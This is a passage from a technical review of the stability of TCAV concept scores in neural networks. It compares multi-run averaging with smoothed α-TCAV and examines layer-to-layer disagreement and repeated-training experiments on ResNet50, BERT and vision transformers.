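If an input's sensitivity is near zero but not exactly zero, its sign eventually stops changing between runs as $N$ grows. If the sensitivities in a class spread smoothly across zero, noise of size $1/\sqrt{N}$ can change the sign for only a fraction of inputs, and that fraction also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The variance of the score depends on pairs of inputs, so for a large class it should eventually fall roughly as $1/N$. For the variance to plateau permanently, a whole group of inputs must have gradients perpendicular to the limiting CAV. This is easiest to imagine where many inputs share the same gradient, as all inputs do at the penultimate layer. Inputs with a gradient of zero don't contribute, because they count as 0 in every run.

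### Averaging over runs

To reduce this variance, Wenkmann and Garreau propose the multi-run TCAV score, which averages the scores from several runs. If $s$ independent runs each have variance $v$, their average has variance $v/s$. If $v$ has reached the plateau and no longer depends on $N$, splitting a fixed pool of random examples into $s$ runs therefore reduces the variance of the score by a factor of $s$ without any new images.

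The law requires the runs to be independent. Separate subsets of random examples meet this requirement, but repeated draws from a small pool overlap. If the scores of any two runs have correlation $r$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{v\,(1 + (s-1)r)}{s},$$

which never falls below $rv$. The second requirement, that $v$ stay the same when each run has fewer examples, is the one that Schnoor and colleagues dispute.

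### How many examples it takes to settle one vote

Schnoor and colleagues analyse the vote of a single input with a Gaussian model. They treat its estimated sensitivity as an average of $N$ independent contributions, each with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Here $\mu$ is the sensitivity that unlimited examples would give, and $N$ counts the examples that vary between runs. The estimate then follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, so the vote is positive with probability

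$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The variance of the vote is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 1/4, when $p$ is one half.

For an exactly neutral input, $\mu = 0$ and the variance is 1/4 at any $N$. For any other input it eventually vanishes, but only once $N$ is well above $(\sigma/\mu)^2$. If $\mu/\sigma = 0.04$, this threshold is 625:

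| Examples $N$ | Probability of a positive vote | Variance of the vote | Variance for a neutral input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.25 |
| 625 | 0.841 | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| 2,500 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 0.25 |

With 100 examples, the weakly sensitive input is hard to tell from a neutral one. Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments used between 10 and 300 random examples per run. Over that range, the variance of this input's vote would fall only from 0.247 to 0.185, and with $\mu/\sigma = 0.01$ it would barely change, from 0.250 to 0.245. A curve that looks flat at 300 examples could therefore come from weakly sensitive inputs, whose variance would fall clearly only with many more examples, rather than from neutral ones.

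The model also makes it possible to work out the cost of splitting a sample. The next table divides 2,500 examples among different numbers of runs, again with $\mu/\sigma = 0.04$:

| Runs $s$ | Examples per run | Mean of the averaged vote | Variance | Variance for a neutral input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.814 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.655 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
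| 100 | 25 | 0.579 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |

Using 25 runs gives a steadier result than a single run, but it lowers the mean from 0.977 to 0.655. Each run has so few examples that it often gets the sign wrong, and averaging many such runs gives a precise estimate of how often that happens. Five runs give a lower mean than one and also a higher variance, because splitting the examples increases the variance of each vote by more than averaging reduces it. For the neutral input, splitting only helps, since the mean stays at 0.5 and the variance falls as $1/s$.

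Whether the lower mean is an error depends on what the score should estimate. If the correct score for this input is 1, because its underlying sensitivity is positive, one run is more accurate, with a mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) of 0.023 compared with 0.128 for 25 runs. Using 25 runs is better if the aim is only a score that another analyst can reproduce with the same procedure.

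The TCAV score of a class also shifts towards 0.5. Suppose that 80% of a class's inputs have $\mu/\sigma = 0.04$ and the other 20% have $\mu/\sigma = -0.04$. With unlimited examples, the score would be 0.8. On average, a single run with 2,500 examples gives 0.786, while 25 runs with 100 examples each give 0.593.

This can distort comparisons between layers, because the noise in the CAV differs from layer to layer. For example, if every input has $\mu/\sigma = 0.04$ at one layer, while at another 70% of inputs are strongly positive and 30% strongly negative, the scores with unlimited examples would be 1 and 0.7. With runs of 100 examples, the first layer averages 0.655 and the second stays at about 0.7, so their order reverses. Adding runs of the same size makes the wrong order look more certain. For the same reason, two studies that use different values of $N$ can have different expected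 multi-run scores for the same network, layer and concept.

### Replacing the hard vote with a smooth one

Schnoor and colleagues blame the instability on the sudden jump from 0 to 1 when a sensitivity crosses zero. Their alternative, α-TCAV, lets an input cast a fractional vote. In the version that adjusts for the noise in each input, the analyst trains one CAV on all the examples and computes the sensitivity $S_i$ of each class input $i$. The next step is to estimate the standard deviation $\tau_i$ that this sensitivity would have if the CAV were trained again on new examples, and to divide by it, giving $t_i = S_i/\tau_i$. With $K$ class inputs, the smoothed score is

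$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Phi(\kappa t_i),$$

where $\kappa$ controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. A very large $\kappa$ brings back the ordinary TCAV score, and a $\kappa$ near zero gives every input a vote of about one half.

For a difference-of-means CAV, $\tau_i$ is fairly easy to compute from the projections of the training activations onto the gradient $g_i$. It is the square root of the sum of two terms, the variance of the projections among the random examples and the variance among the concept examples, each divided by the number of examples in that set. This avoids computing the full covariance matrix, which would have about ten billion entries for a layer of 100,000 activations. The length of the CAV cancels out in $t_i$, so FastCAV and the difference of means give the same smoothed scores.

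Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and assuming all values were equally plausible beforehand. An input with $S_i = 0.4$ and $\tau_i = 0.2$ gets a vote of $\Phi(2) = 0.977$. An input with $S_i = -0.02$ and the same noise gets $\Phi(-0.1) = 0.46$, whereas ordinary TCAV would give it 0. The average vote over the class estimates the share of inputs whose underlying sensitivity is positive.

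The other value, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, makes the smoothed score equal on average to the multi-run score from $s$ runs on the same data. Its variance is never larger, because it removes the randomness in how the examples are split into subsets. For difference-of-means CAVs, the vector from the full sample is the average of the vectors from the $s$ subsets. Given the full-sample vector, each subset vector is that vector plus Gaussian noise with $s-1$ times the full-sample vector's covariance. A subset then gives input $i$ a positive vote with probability exactly $\Phi(t_i/\sqrt{s-1})$. The smoothed score is therefore the average of the multi-run score over all samples with the same full-sample vector.

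This argument holds for the score of a whole class, even though the inputs share a CAV and their votes are correlated. It assumes Gaussian activations, difference-of-means CAVs and a known covariance. In practice the analyst has to estimate the covariance, so the guarantee is only approximate. For logistic regression and SVMs, the full-sample vector is not exactly the average of the subset vectors, so the argument doesn't apply directly.

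The following table compares the options for 2,500 examples, with the same weakly sensitive input as before and with a neutral one:

| Method | Mean, weak input | Variance, weak input | Variance, neutral input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, hard vote | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.25 |
| 25 runs of 100, hard votes | 0.655 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| One vector, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.921 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| One vector, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{24}$ | 0.655 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

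If the multi-run mean of 0.655 is acceptable, smoothing gives the same mean with about 40% less variance for the weak input and about 36% less for the neutral one. If 0.655 is too close to neutral, $\kappa = 1$ gives a mean of 0.921, but with more variance.

Even with smoothing, the variance of the neutral input's vote does not vanish as $N$ grows. With $\kappa = 1$, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 at any sample size, because the sensitivity is divided by $\tau_i$, which shrinks at the same rate as the error in the sensitivity estimate. The variance would vanish if the analyst instead used $\Phi(\alpha S_i)$, where $S_i$ is the raw sensitivity and $\alpha$ stays constant as $N$ grows. However, the score would then depend on the size of the sensitivity, and therefore on the length of the CAV and the arbitrary choice of $\alpha$.

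Schnoor and colleagues checked their formulas by simulating sensitivities from the Gaussian model, with positive, negative and zero $\mu$ and with ten runs in the multi-run score. The simulated means and variances closely matched the predicted ones. Because the simulated sensitivities were drawn from the model, this match confirms the algebra but doesn't show that sensitivities in real networks follow the model. Schnoor and colleagues conclude from their analysis and experiments that the usual practice of splitting the sample needs to be reconsidered.

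### One large sample or many small ones

There is no dispute that anyone who needs the CAV itself to be stable, for example to remove a bias from a network or to steer its outputs, should train one vector on as many examples as possible. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend a difference of means for this purpose.

Wenkmann and Garreau disagree with Schnoor and colleagues about how to compute the TCAV score. In a summary for general readers, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several independent runs for a more stable score, and their paper advises using a modest number of random examples in each run. Schnoor and colleagues would instead train a single vector on all the data and smooth the votes. They accept the $1/s$ law as broadly correct but object that, with a fixed sample, more runs make the vectors noisier and move the score closer to 0.5.

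Wenkmann and Garreau judge a score by its variance alone, while Schnoor and colleagues also count bias and allow a different score. Among hard-vote scores, Wenkmann and Garreau's advice works well when many inputs are neutral or the number of runs is large. They don't claim that it holds everywhere, and they advise analysts to choose the split again for each method and implementation. Under Schnoor and colleagues' assumptions, the smoothed score is better because it can match the multi-run mean with no more variance and can also be set to a less biased value. An analyst who has to keep the original score, perhaps to compare it with published results, still faces the trade-off between bias and variance.

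Computing time is unlikely to determine the choice between separate runs and a single vector. Wenkmann and Garreau found that doubling the number of runs multiplied computing time by about 1.5, but with differences of means the extra runs only require averaging subsets of activations that the network has already computed. Separate runs also have the advantage of directly showing how much the score varies, which Kim and colleagues' t-test requires. With a single vector, the analyst has to calculate the uncertainty of the class score from the estimated covariance.

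The dispute also arises only if the number of random examples is fixed, and these are often plentiful. With enough images, an analyst can make $N$ large enough that most votes rarely change between runs, then add more runs of that size to reduce the variance without moving the score closer to 0.5.

Concept examples are usually scarcer than random ones, and they limit both approaches. Suppose there are 2,500 random examples but only 30 concept examples, and both kinds vary equally along an input's gradient. The concept examples then account for about 99% of the variance of the sensitivity. If a weakly sensitive input would get a positive vote with probability 0.977 when only the random examples are redrawn, that probability would fall to 0.59 when the concept examples are redrawn too. Splitting the random examples into 25 runs would not reveal this, since every run would use the same 30 concept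 examples.

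## Measurements across the layers of trained networks

Training a CAV repeatedly at one layer does not show what would happen at another, so Nicolson and colleagues compared layers in trained networks in two ways. They measured how close the CAVs of two layers come to having the same effect on the network, and they counted how often different layers give conflicting TCAV scores.

### The consistency error for "striped"

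The main example is "striped" in a ResNet-50 that had learned to classify the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Nicolson and colleagues trained one CAV, $v_1$, at an earlier layer and another, $v_2$, at a later one. For each image, they added $v_1$ to the earlier activations and ran the network forward to the later layer. The consistency error is the distance between the result and the later layer's normal activations plus $v_2$:

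$$\epsilon = \lVert f(a + v_1) - (f(a) + v_2) \rVert .$$

An error of zero on every image would mean exact layer consistency, which the theory makes unlikely in a nonlinear network. To judge how large the error was, the researchers kept $v_1$ fixed and replaced $v_2$ with other vectors. An optimised vector, which they found by adjusting $v_2$ in small steps to reduce the error, gave the smallest error. Ordinary "striped" CAVs gave a larger error, and random CAVs gave the largest. No vector brought the error to zero. The CAVs of the two layers are therefore related but not equivalent.

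Let $d = f(a + v_1) - f(a)$ be the change that $v_1$ causes at the later layer, so that the error is the length of $d - v_2$. If $d$ and $v_2$ both have length 1 and form an angle $\theta$, the error is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, which is 0.52 at 30 degrees, 1 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at 90 degrees. A random vector would have an error of about 1.41, because two unrelated directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular. Adding no vector would give an error of 1, so when $\theta$ is more than 60 degrees, adding $v_1$ gives a larger error than adding nothing.

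The optimised vector still has an error because $d$ differs from image to image and a single $v_2$ can't match all of its values. Nicolson and colleagues started the optimisation from several CAVs and reached nearly the same error each time, so they probably found the minimum. However, they optimised only the later vector, and some other $v_1$ might have a closer match. The ordinary CAV has a larger error than the optimised vector because the usual training procedure didn't find the better match.

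Part of the error could come from length rather than direction, since the researchers set every added vector to 1% of the average activation length at its layer. They therefore varied the later vector's length between 0 and 2%. The best length gave only a slightly smaller error than 1% did, so length explains little of the mismatch. The adjustment reduced the error more for ordinary CAVs than for optimised ones, as the geometry predicts for vectors at a wider angle to $d$. At the best length the error is $\sin\theta$, so adjusting the length lowers the error only from 0.52 to 0.50 at 30 degrees, but from 1.29 to 0.98 at 80 degrees.

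A further comparison by Nicolson and colleagues is less informative. They fed $v_1$ through the intermediate layers, as if it were an ordinary activation vector, and used the output $f(v_1)$ in place of $v_2$. The error was again above zero, which they take as a sign that the network doesn't preserve vector addition. But a layer that computes $Ma + b$ has perfectly consistent vectors, with $v_2 = Mv_1$, and would still give an error in this test because $f(v_1)$ also includes the constant $b$.

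The error also varied with depth in ResNet-50, whose layers are grouped into four stages. For "striped", it tended to fall through the third stage and rose at the start of the fourth. Ranking the layers by error gave roughly the same order for all the types of vector compared, so most of this pattern probably reflects how the network transforms any small change rather than anything specific to stripes.

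### A peak in the middle of a vision transformer

In 2024, Walker measured the same error in a vision transformer that sorts small images into ten classes, such as aeroplane, bird and ship. Each CAV separated one class from another, rather than a concept from random images. For pairs such as aeroplane and bird, the error peaked at layers 5 and 6 and was lowest in the late layers. Walker tentatively suggests that early layers arrange images by broad features, middle layers form finer distinctions and late layers refine them. Classifiers could already tell the classes apart fairly accurately by layer 6, so their accuracy indicated little about what the later layers did.

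The peak is hard to interpret because the error is an absolute distance. In Walker's formula, each added vector is as long as the average activation vector (in the ResNet-50 experiments, it is 1% of that length), so a layer with longer activations would have a larger error even if the angle between the vectors stayed the same. The ResNet-50 results are also a reason to check whether random vectors have the same peak, but Walker's depth curves cover only concept vectors.

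The lower error of Walker's boundary vectors is easier to interpret because the classifier-based CAVs were tested on the same layers with the same scaling. However, that comparison covers layers 10 and 11, and boundary vectors are based on fewer examples in late layers, where the procedure finds fewer pairs of boundary points.

### Conflicting scores from accurate classifiers

Two vectors can have a large consistency error and still give the same TCAV score, so Nicolson and colleagues also compared the scores directly. For this they created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which they know the role of each concept. Every image contains four simple objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations of two or three of these properties, such as "solid red squares". A small network with six convolutional layers reached an accuracy of 99.98% on new images, which it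 could hardly have done without using the concepts correctly.

For the class "solid red squares", the shape "cross" had a positive influence at the fourth layer and a negative one at the fifth. The shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, so poor classifiers can't explain this change. One unusual set of random examples is also unlikely to explain it, because each score is an average over 30 CAVs with different random examples.

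The fifth layer's result fits the known rules better. In a similar case, Nicolson and colleagues expect a concept outside the class definition to have a low score or no significant one, since an object that is a cross can't also be a square. But the rules specify only what the network should output, not how the fourth layer represents a cross. If the fourth layer's CAV represents straight edges, for example, which crosses and squares share, a positive score would be correct for that vector and only the label "cross" would be wrong. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the conflict makes it difficult to say how the class responds to crosses.

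In the ImageNet network, Nicolson and colleagues found that "striped" favoured the classes tiger and leopard at the last block they tested. At earlier layers, neither class seemed sensitive to stripes, although the classifiers were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. An analyst who tested only an earlier layer would conclude that stripes don't matter to the tiger class. The late layer's result also calls for caution, because leopards have spots and the CAV there may represent something like patterned fur. The study found further conflicts between layers for the classes car wheel, dock, sidewalk and lionfish.

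A concept can have an effect at an early layer and still get a neutral score there, if moving along the CAV raises the output for half of the images and lowers it for the other half. Such a split is less likely near the output, where less of the network remains to make the effect depend on the rest of the image. Some concepts may therefore appear to become important in late layers partly because the gradients become more alike across images.

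A further complication with the ruler example from the melanoma network is that the layer where a ruler seemed to count against a malignant prediction was the final block, where a single CAV's score is either 0 or 1.

### How often the layers disagree

To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer consistency score. Despite the name, it measures whether TCAV scores agree in direction, not whether the vectors have layer consistency. If $q$ is the fraction of layers whose TCAV score is above the null score, then

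$$S_{\text{consistent}} = \lvert 2(q - 0.5) \rvert .$$

If three of four layers are above the null score, then $q = 0.75$ and the layer consistency score is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. The consistency score is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of the null score and 0 if they split evenly.

The researchers computed this score for 690 combinations of class and concept in a simpler version of Elements, where it averaged 0.841, and for 96 combinations in the ImageNet network, where it averaged 0.868. Coin flips would give much lower averages. With four layers there are 16 equally likely outcomes, of which six are even splits (scoring 0), eight are three-to-one splits (0.5) and two are unanimous (1), so the mean is $(6 \times 0 + 8 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1)/16 = 0.375$. For the eight layers used in the ImageNet experiment, the mean is 0.273.

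| | Elements | Coin flips, four layers | ImageNet | Coin flips, eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.841 | 0.375 | 0.868 | 0.273 |
| Share equal to 0 | 5.5% | 37.5% | 2.1% | 27.3% |
| Share at or below 0.5 | 23% | 87.5% | 14% | 93.0% |

Nicolson and colleagues generally leave out two of the Elements network's six layers, so the column for four layers fits that network. They leave out the last layer because it gives all-or-nothing scores, and the second because its classifiers fall below their 90% accuracy threshold.

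The layers agree far more often than chance would produce, but they disagree substantially on about one combination in four in Elements and one in seven in ImageNet. These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk of using a single layer. With four layers, two picked at random conflict half of the time when the layers split three to one and two-thirds of the time when they split evenly. If every Elements combination used four layers, two analysts who picked different layers at random would reach opposite conclusions roughly 12% of the time.

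The averages probably somewhat overstate the agreement between layers. With eight layers, the layer consistency score is always a multiple of 0.25, so any score below 0.2 must be 0. But seven of the 96 ImageNet combinations scored below 0.2, and only two of them (2.1% of the 96) scored exactly 0. The other five scores must come from fewer than eight layers. A four-to-three split among seven layers, for instance, gives 0.14. Nicolson and colleagues probably count only layers with a significant TCAV score, as their description of the metric suggests. If so, a combination with only one significant layer automatically scores 1, and a concept that matters only at a late layer, as "striped" seems to for tigers, could count as perfect agreement.

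Coin flips are also an easy standard to beat, because neighbouring layers hold similar information and even vectors that represent a concept badly should agree to some extent. The eight ImageNet layers all come from the later part of the network, partly because testing every layer would have taken too much computation. The researchers also chose the six classes and 16 concepts themselves. The rate of conflict could be higher with early layers included, or different with another set of concepts.

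### Results from other architectures

Later studies cover more kinds of network, but few report comparable rates. He et al. describe large fluctuations between layers in three convolutional networks, while Aslam et al. find that earlier layers generally agree with the penultimate one.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, computed scores at every layer of a vision transformer. This kind of transformer divides an image into patches and has an extra vector, the classification token, that collects information for the prediction. The researchers used a variant of TCAV that gives more weight to the patches from which this token draws the most information. They trained 50 CAVs per concept and tested 200 images for each of four ImageNet classes: dalmatian, dog sled, fire engine and zebra. In most cases,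 the concept they considered most relevant to the class had the highest score in the deeper layers. They suggest that the network relies increasingly on the most relevant concepts towards the end of its computation.

Part of this pattern follows from the design, in which each CAV separates one concept from a mixture of all the others in the comparison. If each vector were a difference of means and every concept had equal weight, the vectors would sum to zero, and so would their sensitivities for any image. A positive sensitivity for one concept would then require a negative one for at least one other. Eggen and colleagues use logistic regression, so this holds only approximately. It also doesn't explain why the relevant concept has the highest sensitivity mainly in deeper layers.

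They attribute the variability in their results to unstable CAVs, which depend on the example images and on how the classifier is trained. Averaging over 50 independent draws reduces the noise from the negative examples about sevenfold, so this noise can account for only small differences between the layers' average scores. Larger differences would have to come from the choice of concept images, the classifier or a real change in the network.

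### Tests against a known answer

Concept scores that agree across layers aren't necessarily correct. In the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues found that the scores of many medical concepts were consistent across layers, but the classifiers behind them were only 50% to 65% accurate when the contrast images were random. When the contrast images were chosen because they lacked the concept, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar to each other. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

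Checking whether a layer is the right choice requires a network for which the correct TCAV result is known in advance. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 such networks on photographs of skin lesions. Each network learned to detect a single feature that dermatologists look for, such as visible blood vessels. To keep the networks from relying on other features, the researchers paired images that differed in the target feature but were similar in six others. They then ran TCAV at a middle layer and at the last layer, using four combinations of concept images and test images at each. A network passed if its target feature had the highest score, and that score was significant, in at least six of the eight settings.

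Eleven of the 16 networks passed. Each layer contributed four settings, and passing required the right answer in at least half of the settings at each layer, so the middle and last layers of these networks mostly agreed on the correct feature. This result may be partly circular, because the same model supplied the labels used to train the networks and to choose the concept images.

Eleven of the 12 ResNet-50 networks passed, while all four vision transformers failed. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of TCAV's weak performance to all-or-nothing scores at the last layers of convolutional networks. That can't explain four of the five failures, because they occurred in transformers.

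They also tested a network trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, in which TCAV should have found little. They divided its largest effect (the greatest distance between a feature's mean score and the null score) by the median largest effect in real melanoma classifiers. The ratio was 0.65 at the middle layers and 0.90 at the last layers, so both failed the test by exceeding the limit of 0.25 set in advance.

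The middle layers did better here, but the comparison uses only one shuffled network. All-or-nothing scores would produce a difference in this direction because they ignore how weakly a vector affects the output. If the sign is the same in every run, the mean score is 0 or 1, about as far from the null score as possible, even in a network that has learned nothing about melanoma.

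## Experiments that repeat the training of the vector or of the network

The comparisons between layers mostly use averages over many CAVs, so they don't show how far a single run can differ from the average, or whether another network of the same design would give the same result. An analyst can measure the first kind of variation by retraining the CAV on a fixed network with new examples or a new optimiser seed, and the second by retraining the network and repeating the whole analysis. Experiments of the first kind go back to 2019, while the second kind is much rarer.

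### Early repeats on fixed networks

Martin measured how much TCAV scores vary in Inception V3 when only the training of the CAV changes. For the concept "striped" and the zebra class, Martin combined ten separate sets of 50 random images with ten random splits into training and test images, which gave 100 scores per layer. Each split left 34 of the 50 concept images for training. The table shows the results at a middle block, mixed6, and a late one, mixed9.

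| Fitting method | Mean, mixed6 | Standard deviation, mixed6 | Mean, mixed9 | Standard deviation, mixed9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, one fit | 0.83 | 0.054 | 0.48 | 0.284 |
| SVM, average of 100 fits | 0.85 | 0.021 | 0.45 | 0.166 |
| Difference of means, 50 random images | 0.87 | 0.012 | 0.56 | 0.085 |
| Difference of means, 500 random images | 0.87 | 0.010 | 0.56 | 0.042 |

With a single SVM fit, the default in the original code, a run at mixed9 could easily score 0.2 or 0.8. Much of this noise comes from the optimiser's random seed rather than the images. For the second row, Martin fitted the SVM to the same examples 100 times with different seeds and averaged the results, which removed about 85% of the score's variance at mixed6 and two-thirds at mixed9. The default settings limit the number of optimiser steps, so a fit can stop before it reaches the best solution.

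The difference of means has no optimiser, so its remaining variation comes from the examples. Using ten times as many random images halved the standard deviation at mixed9 but hardly changed it at mixed6. If the random images were the only source of noise, and the score responded in proportion to that noise, the standard deviation would have fallen by a factor of about 3.2. The splits also change which concept images go into the vector, and adding random images does not reduce that variation.

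In a separate check, Martin found that a new random set shifted the scores far more than a new split did. The comparison is uneven because two splits share about 23 of their 34 concept images on average, while two random sets share none.

Repeating a fit with one method can't reveal a bias in that method. For "grassland" and the lion class at mixed9, Martin's 25 runs with logistic regression averaged 0.38 (standard deviation 0.12), while 25 runs with differences of means averaged 0.84 (standard deviation 0.07). An analyst who used only logistic regression would conclude that grassland counts against "lion", one who used only differences of means would conclude the opposite, and more runs would make both more confident.

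Scores that vary little between runs can also conflict between layers. With vectors computed as differences of means, "dotted" scored 0.10 for zebras at mixed9 and 0.99 at the next block, mixed10, with standard deviations of 0.040 and 0.006. Only average pooling and the final linear map follow mixed10, so a single vector's score there is close to 0 or 1. The small spread at mixed10 therefore shows that the sign of the directional derivative rarely changed between runs, which is much weaker evidence than a precise measurement of the score.

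Scores near the output can be misleading, as vectors trained to separate two random sets show. For the zebra class, Martin trained ten such vectors at each of five blocks. The standard deviation of their scores rose steadily with depth, from 0.07 at mixed4 to 0.32 at mixed9 and 0.50 at mixed10, which is about the maximum for numbers between 0 and 1. A likely reason is that gradients become more alike across images in later layers, so a vector's directional derivatives tend to have the same sign for most images. A single meaningless vector will therefore often score near 0 or 1 in a late layer, so an extreme score from one run is weaker evidence there than in an early layer.

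Martin also compared the vectors after discarding concept images. At the block mixed8, Martin repeatedly kept only four of the 34 "striped" images and trained a new vector by logistic regression or difference of means. The cosine similarity with the original vector never fell below about 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees. For "grassland" the minimum was about 0.6, or 53 degrees. Martin attributes this to photographs of grassland differing more from one another than striped textures do, and the grassland activations do lie further from their mean on average (98.8, against 75.3 for "striped"). Two analysts who each collected their own images would probably get less similar vectors, because Martin's reduced and original vectors shared the four remaining concept images and all the random images.

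Soni, Shah and colleagues (*Adversarial TCAV*, 2020) measured how well a CAV retrieves images of its concept. They sorted test images by concept sensitivity and computed recall, the share of relevant images found. For example, a vector for "tail" should find the Egyptian cats and tiger cats. They repeated this with 50 random seeds at a late layer of three image networks. In VGG16, recall for "tail" averaged 52% but ranged from 18% to 86%. In ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, it ranged from 3% to 85%.

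These ranges probably overstate the instability of ordinary TCAV. Soni and colleagues fitted their vectors with the perceptron loss, which is zero for every boundary that separates the two sets, so training can end at any of them. Their algorithm also contrasts the concept images with random noise, whereas most studies use photographs.

To reduce this variation, Soni and colleagues first change every input slightly in the direction that raises the network's score for its predicted class, which is meant to separate the concept activations from the contrast activations. They then average ten classifiers trained on different contrast examples. Together, these steps reduced the standard deviation of recall in VGG16 from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points for "tail" and from 11.1 to 3.4 for "fins". Averaging ten independent results would divide the standard deviation by the square root of ten, giving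 6.6 and 3.5, so averaging alone could account for almost all of the improvement. But Soni and colleagues saw no further gain from averaging 100 classifiers. Fully independent errors would have produced one, so some of the remaining variation must be common to all the classifiers in a run.

### Four fitting methods and up to 300 random examples

Wenkmann and Garreau carried out a much broader set of repeats. They drew between 10 and 300 random examples, trained a batch of vectors for each setting to measure the variance, and repeated the whole procedure up to ten times. The concept examples stayed the same throughout. Their networks cover four kinds of data:

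- **Images:** ResNet50, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".
- **Tables:** a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with the concepts "male" and "female".
- **Text:** the language models BERT and SmolLM2 on film reviews, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts.
- **Images with text:** CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, and LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures.

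They compared logistic regression, SVMs, differences of means and concept activation regions, which generalise CAVs to curved boundaries. For most settings, they fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to the CAV variance. If the variance were exactly proportional to $1/N$, $b$ would be 0.

Wenkmann and Garreau don't state whether they scaled the vectors to equal length before comparing the fitting methods, but their numbers suggest that they did. The variance of vectors of length 1 equals one minus the squared length of their average, so it can't exceed 1. At $N = 10$, the fitted curves lie between about 0.12 and 1.07 across very different networks and methods. For "male" in the income network, all four curves from SVMs and concept activation regions lie between 0.93 and 1.05, as expected for nearly random vectors of length 1. Without scaling, we would not expect the values to share this upper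 limit. The few values slightly above 1 could be due to errors in the fitted curves.

If the vectors did have length 1, the variance also gives the average cosine similarity between repeated CAVs. For two vectors $u$ and $u'$ from independent runs,

$$\mathbb{E}[u \cdot u'] = \lVert \mathbb{E}[u] \rVert^2 = 1 - \text{CAV variance} .$$

The next table applies this to the fitted curves for the second and third of ResNet50's four stages and for an early layer of BERT. It leaves out concept activation regions, whose vectors are in a different space.

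| Layer and method | Fitted CAV variance | At $N = 10$ | At $N = 200$ | Implied cosine at $N = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 stage 2, logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.100$ | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| ResNet50 stage 2, SVM | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50 stage 2, difference of means | $7.24/N + 0.011$ | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| ResNet50 stage 3, logistic regression | $5.58/N + 0.064$ | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
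| ResNet50 stage 3, SVM | $2.12/N + 0.538$ | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| ResNet50 stage 3, difference of means | $4.13/N + 0.000$ | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| BERT layer 2, logistic regression | $4.02/N + 0.121$ | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| BERT layer 2, SVM | $2.69/N + 0.215$ | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| BERT layer 2, difference of means | $2.42/N + 0.000$ | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With ten random images, two vectors for the same texture at stage 2 would be 74 to 83 degrees apart, depending on the method, even though they share all their concept images. With 200 random images, two difference-of-means vectors would be about 18 degrees apart, and two SVM vectors would be about 60 degrees apart. The accuracy of these angles depends on the fitted curves and the assumption about length, but small errors in either would not explain the gap between the methods at 200 images.

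Only the differences of means follow the 1/N law closely. For the SVM at stage 2, the constant makes up 97% of the fitted variance at $N = 200$, so if the curve holds beyond the tested range, using 2,000 random images would hardly reduce the variance. One possible explanation is that the SVM's weights shrink towards zero as $N$ grows, so that scaling them back to length 1 reveals a direction that never converged. The other is that TCAV's default SVM uses the same random optimiser that caused much of the noise in Martin's experiments, and more images don't remove that noise.

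Wenkmann and Garreau conclude from a test on the income network that the optimiser matters little. They repeated the analysis with several seeds for the starting weights of the fit, and the variance curves nearly coincided. However, each curve measures the spread between draws of random examples, so the match shows that this spread is about the same for every seed, but not how far the vector moves when only the seed changes. The test also used logistic regression and a network far smaller than ResNet50. Martin's average of 100 SVM fits to the same examples is a more direct test of the optimiser's effect, which was large in that case.

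The fitted curves for logistic regression on images call for some caution. An earlier version of the paper reports that the variance rises at first and falls only after about 200 random images, but a curve of the form $a/N + b$ cannot rise and then fall. The later version omits this remark and keeps the same fitted values.

### Do the scores settle too?

Wenkmann and Garreau suspect that borderline points cause the plateau in the variance of the TCAV score, but their fitted values point to the fitting method as a further cause. At BERT's fourth layer, going from 10 to 200 random examples changes the variances as follows:

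| Method | CAV variance | Variance of the score | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.52 to 0.12 | 0.056 to 0.024 | 0.24 to 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 0.33 to 0.02 | 0.045 to 0.002 | 0.21 to 0.05 |

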